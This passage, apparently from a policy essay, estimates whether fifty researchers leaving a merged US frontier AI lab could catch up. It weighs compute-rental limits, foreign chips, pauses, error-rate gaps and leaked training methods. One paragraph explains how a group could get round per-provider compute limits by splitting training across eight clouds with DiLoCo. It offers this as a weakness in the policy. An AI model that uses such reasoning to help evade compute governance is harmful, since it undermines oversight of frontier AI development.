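The objection most relevant to the fifty is that Mistral and other foreign companies already hire people from American labs and buy American chips, and the government doesn't try to stop them. The author agreed that staff could probably move abroad, but not with their company's technology, its money or enough chips. A mass departure would also provoke a stronger reaction than a few people leaving at a time.

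Most of Redwood's reasons therefore apply only to companies. Fifty people own no data centers or model weights, and they could move to Paris with their savings and what they remember. The obstacles would return once they founded a company there and needed chips, a bank and investors. Venture capitalists put about $340 billion into American startups in 2025 but only $58 billion into European ones. Redwood thinks that what people remember is probably not enough to compete with the American labs, and the record of most of the spinouts fits that view.

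### What the fifty could build under different rules

The table gives rough results for three possible situations. It uses the catch-up formula from the previous section and assumes no skill advantage, fixed compute and methods that improve threefold a year. The last two columns show how long the group would need to match models trained with the methods its members knew when they left. Neither includes the time to set up a lab.

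| Situation | Largest final run | Time to match a Grok 4-sized run | Time to match a run ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clouds keep renting, and the group spends a tenth of its $1 billion on the final run | 4–7 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.8 to 2.4 years | 3.9 to 4.5 years |
| Clouds refuse any run above 10^24 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 5.7 years | 7.8 years |
| A foreign company provides 18,000 Grace Blackwell chips for two months | 9 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.6 years | 3.7 years |

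If cloud providers keep renting out chips, the fifty researchers would probably start slowly and then produce a useful model that trails the best open ones, much as Thinking Machines did. They would be unlikely to reach the frontier, because the merged lab could combine its members' chips. Forethought's international project would fund training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. By the same formula, a frontier run ten times larger would take the group 2.1 more years to match.

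If cloud providers refuse large rentals, the effect depends on the limit. A limit of 10^27 FLOP would not affect a group with $1 billion. Under a limit of 10^24, the fifty could still pretrain a model with about as much compute as Olmo 3, but they would do better to start from someone else's weights. Prime Intellect's two months of further training on 512 chips took about 8 × 10^23 operations, assuming the chips ran at 30 percent of full speed. That would fit under the limit if the rule counted only new training.

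A limit on each rental would also be fairly easy to evade. The group could rent from eight cloud companies, stay under the limit at each, and combine the sites using DiLoCo, though it would lose about a third of its compute by doing so. To prevent this, the companies would have to share information about their customers. If they did, the fifty would most likely become a small company that adapts open models, and those who most wanted to train large models would look for jobs elsewhere.

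A foreign supplier could give the group its best chance, but that chance would also be the least secure. In *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, the policy analyst describes how several countries could jointly fund a lab that runs like a private company. They would hire top engineers, give them enormous compute and leave them alone. He expects the United States would try to stop it with tariffs, or by blocking Nvidia chip sales and access to American coding agents. In return, the countries could threaten to withhold Dutch chipmaking machines or South Korean memory chips. Leicht thinks this probably won't happen. It would be even less likely if the Netherlands and South Korea had already joined an American-led project.

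Joining a foreign company that already has chips would be quicker. The third row of the table uses the 18,000 chips at Mistral's data center in Essonne. The United States could refuse to sell Mistral any more, but it couldn't easily switch off the ones already there. The fifty might use those chips to help build the best model outside the merged lab and China, then fall behind if no more arrived.

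### If the merged lab slows down

These outcomes depend on the merged lab continuing to advance, but some people want a single project partly so that it can pause. Forethought thinks being able to pause for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable.

If the leaders' effective compute grows fifteenfold a year and the group's grows threefold, the gap widens fivefold every year. If the merged lab stops improving its models while methods elsewhere keep getting better, the gap shrinks threefold a year, and the table then shows how long the group would take to reach the frontier. A six-month pause would barely matter, but a group that could rent chips might catch up during a pause of four or five years, if its money lasted. A pause would also give people a new reason to leave, since anyone who wanted to train larger models would have to do it elsewhere.

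*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) describes a similar effect that occurs without a pause. Better methods usually help the leaders too, but the leaders have little left to gain on tasks their models already do almost perfectly, so smaller developers catch up on those tasks. A pause would similarly limit the leaders' gains on every task.

Without a pause, whether the gap closes depends partly on how people measure it. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown et al., 2026) compares developers on a fixed budget with a frontier whose spending keeps growing. It proves that the gap eventually disappears on any measure with a maximum, such as a test scored from 0 to 100 percent. On a measure without a maximum, such as the length of task a model can complete, the gap generally disappears only if the measure grows extremely slowly, at a rate below the logarithm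 of the logarithm of compute.

Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times as much compute. Suppose the group and the merged lab both start with models that get 8 percent of answers wrong, and the group's effective compute grows threefold a year while the merged lab's grows fifteenfold. After 4.1 years, the group's error rate is 4 percent and the merged lab's is about 1.4 percent. After 8.2 years, the rates are 2 percent and 0.26 percent. Between those two points, the difference in test scores narrows from 2.6 points to 1.7, but the merged lab's model goes from making about a third as many errors as the group's to about an eighth. Someone asking a single question would hardly notice the difference, but it would matter a great deal to someone running an agent through hundreds of steps without supervision.

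However, methods outside the labs might not keep improving threefold a year during a pause. Rodriguez and Cox summarize Kokotajlo's view that Chinese progress largely depends on American progress, so slowing the United States would slow China too. A departing group would also slow down, because it would have fewer new ideas to copy and no stronger models to distill.

Progress could also slow because many of the best methods need large training runs to be useful. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better methods stop helping once they have made full use of the available compute. A group with a fixed number of chips would then eventually stop improving. But the paper suggests that researchers may have developed methods for large runs because compute kept growing. If compute were limited for a long time, they might find methods that work better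 in small runs, and Barnett's count suggests that they could test many of them on a few chips. If the yearly gain fell from threefold to 1.5-fold, a group with a 25-fold compute gap would need 7.9 years to catch up instead of 2.9.

A long pause would need rules for everyone outside the merged lab. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused but didn't enforce the rules elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years. Their proposed agreement therefore restricts research as well as chips, and inspectors would use interviews and whistleblowers to check for banned work.

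### Who could use a leaked idea

The fifty might affect the balance more through what they tell others than through the models they build. Suppose they know an unpublished method that makes training five times as efficient. If they have a twenty-fifth of the frontier's compute, they still face a fivefold gap after using it. A company with as many chips as the leaders but only a fifth of their efficiency could catch up by training a new model with the same method.

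The difference is even larger for methods that work better at scale, such as the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues found that the older LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. They put the ratio at about 77 for the amounts of compute common in 2017. Knowing about the transformer would have been useful to a small lab, but several times more valuable to a company with a large cluster.

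Such companies would still exist after a merger. Amazon, Microsoft and Alibaba all train their own models and have many chips. If one of them hired a few of the fifty, it could gain more from their knowledge than the whole group could on rented hardware.

Hiring a lab's people doesn't always reproduce what made the lab good. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard argues that a top team depends on a particular combination of researchers, leaders and purpose, and cites Meta's expensive hiring as evidence. If so, a forced merger could weaken the labs it combined even if nobody resigned.

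A single method is much easier to pass on than a team's way of working. Just seeing that o1's long reasoning worked helped DeepSeek build R1 within months, because it already had the chips to try the method.
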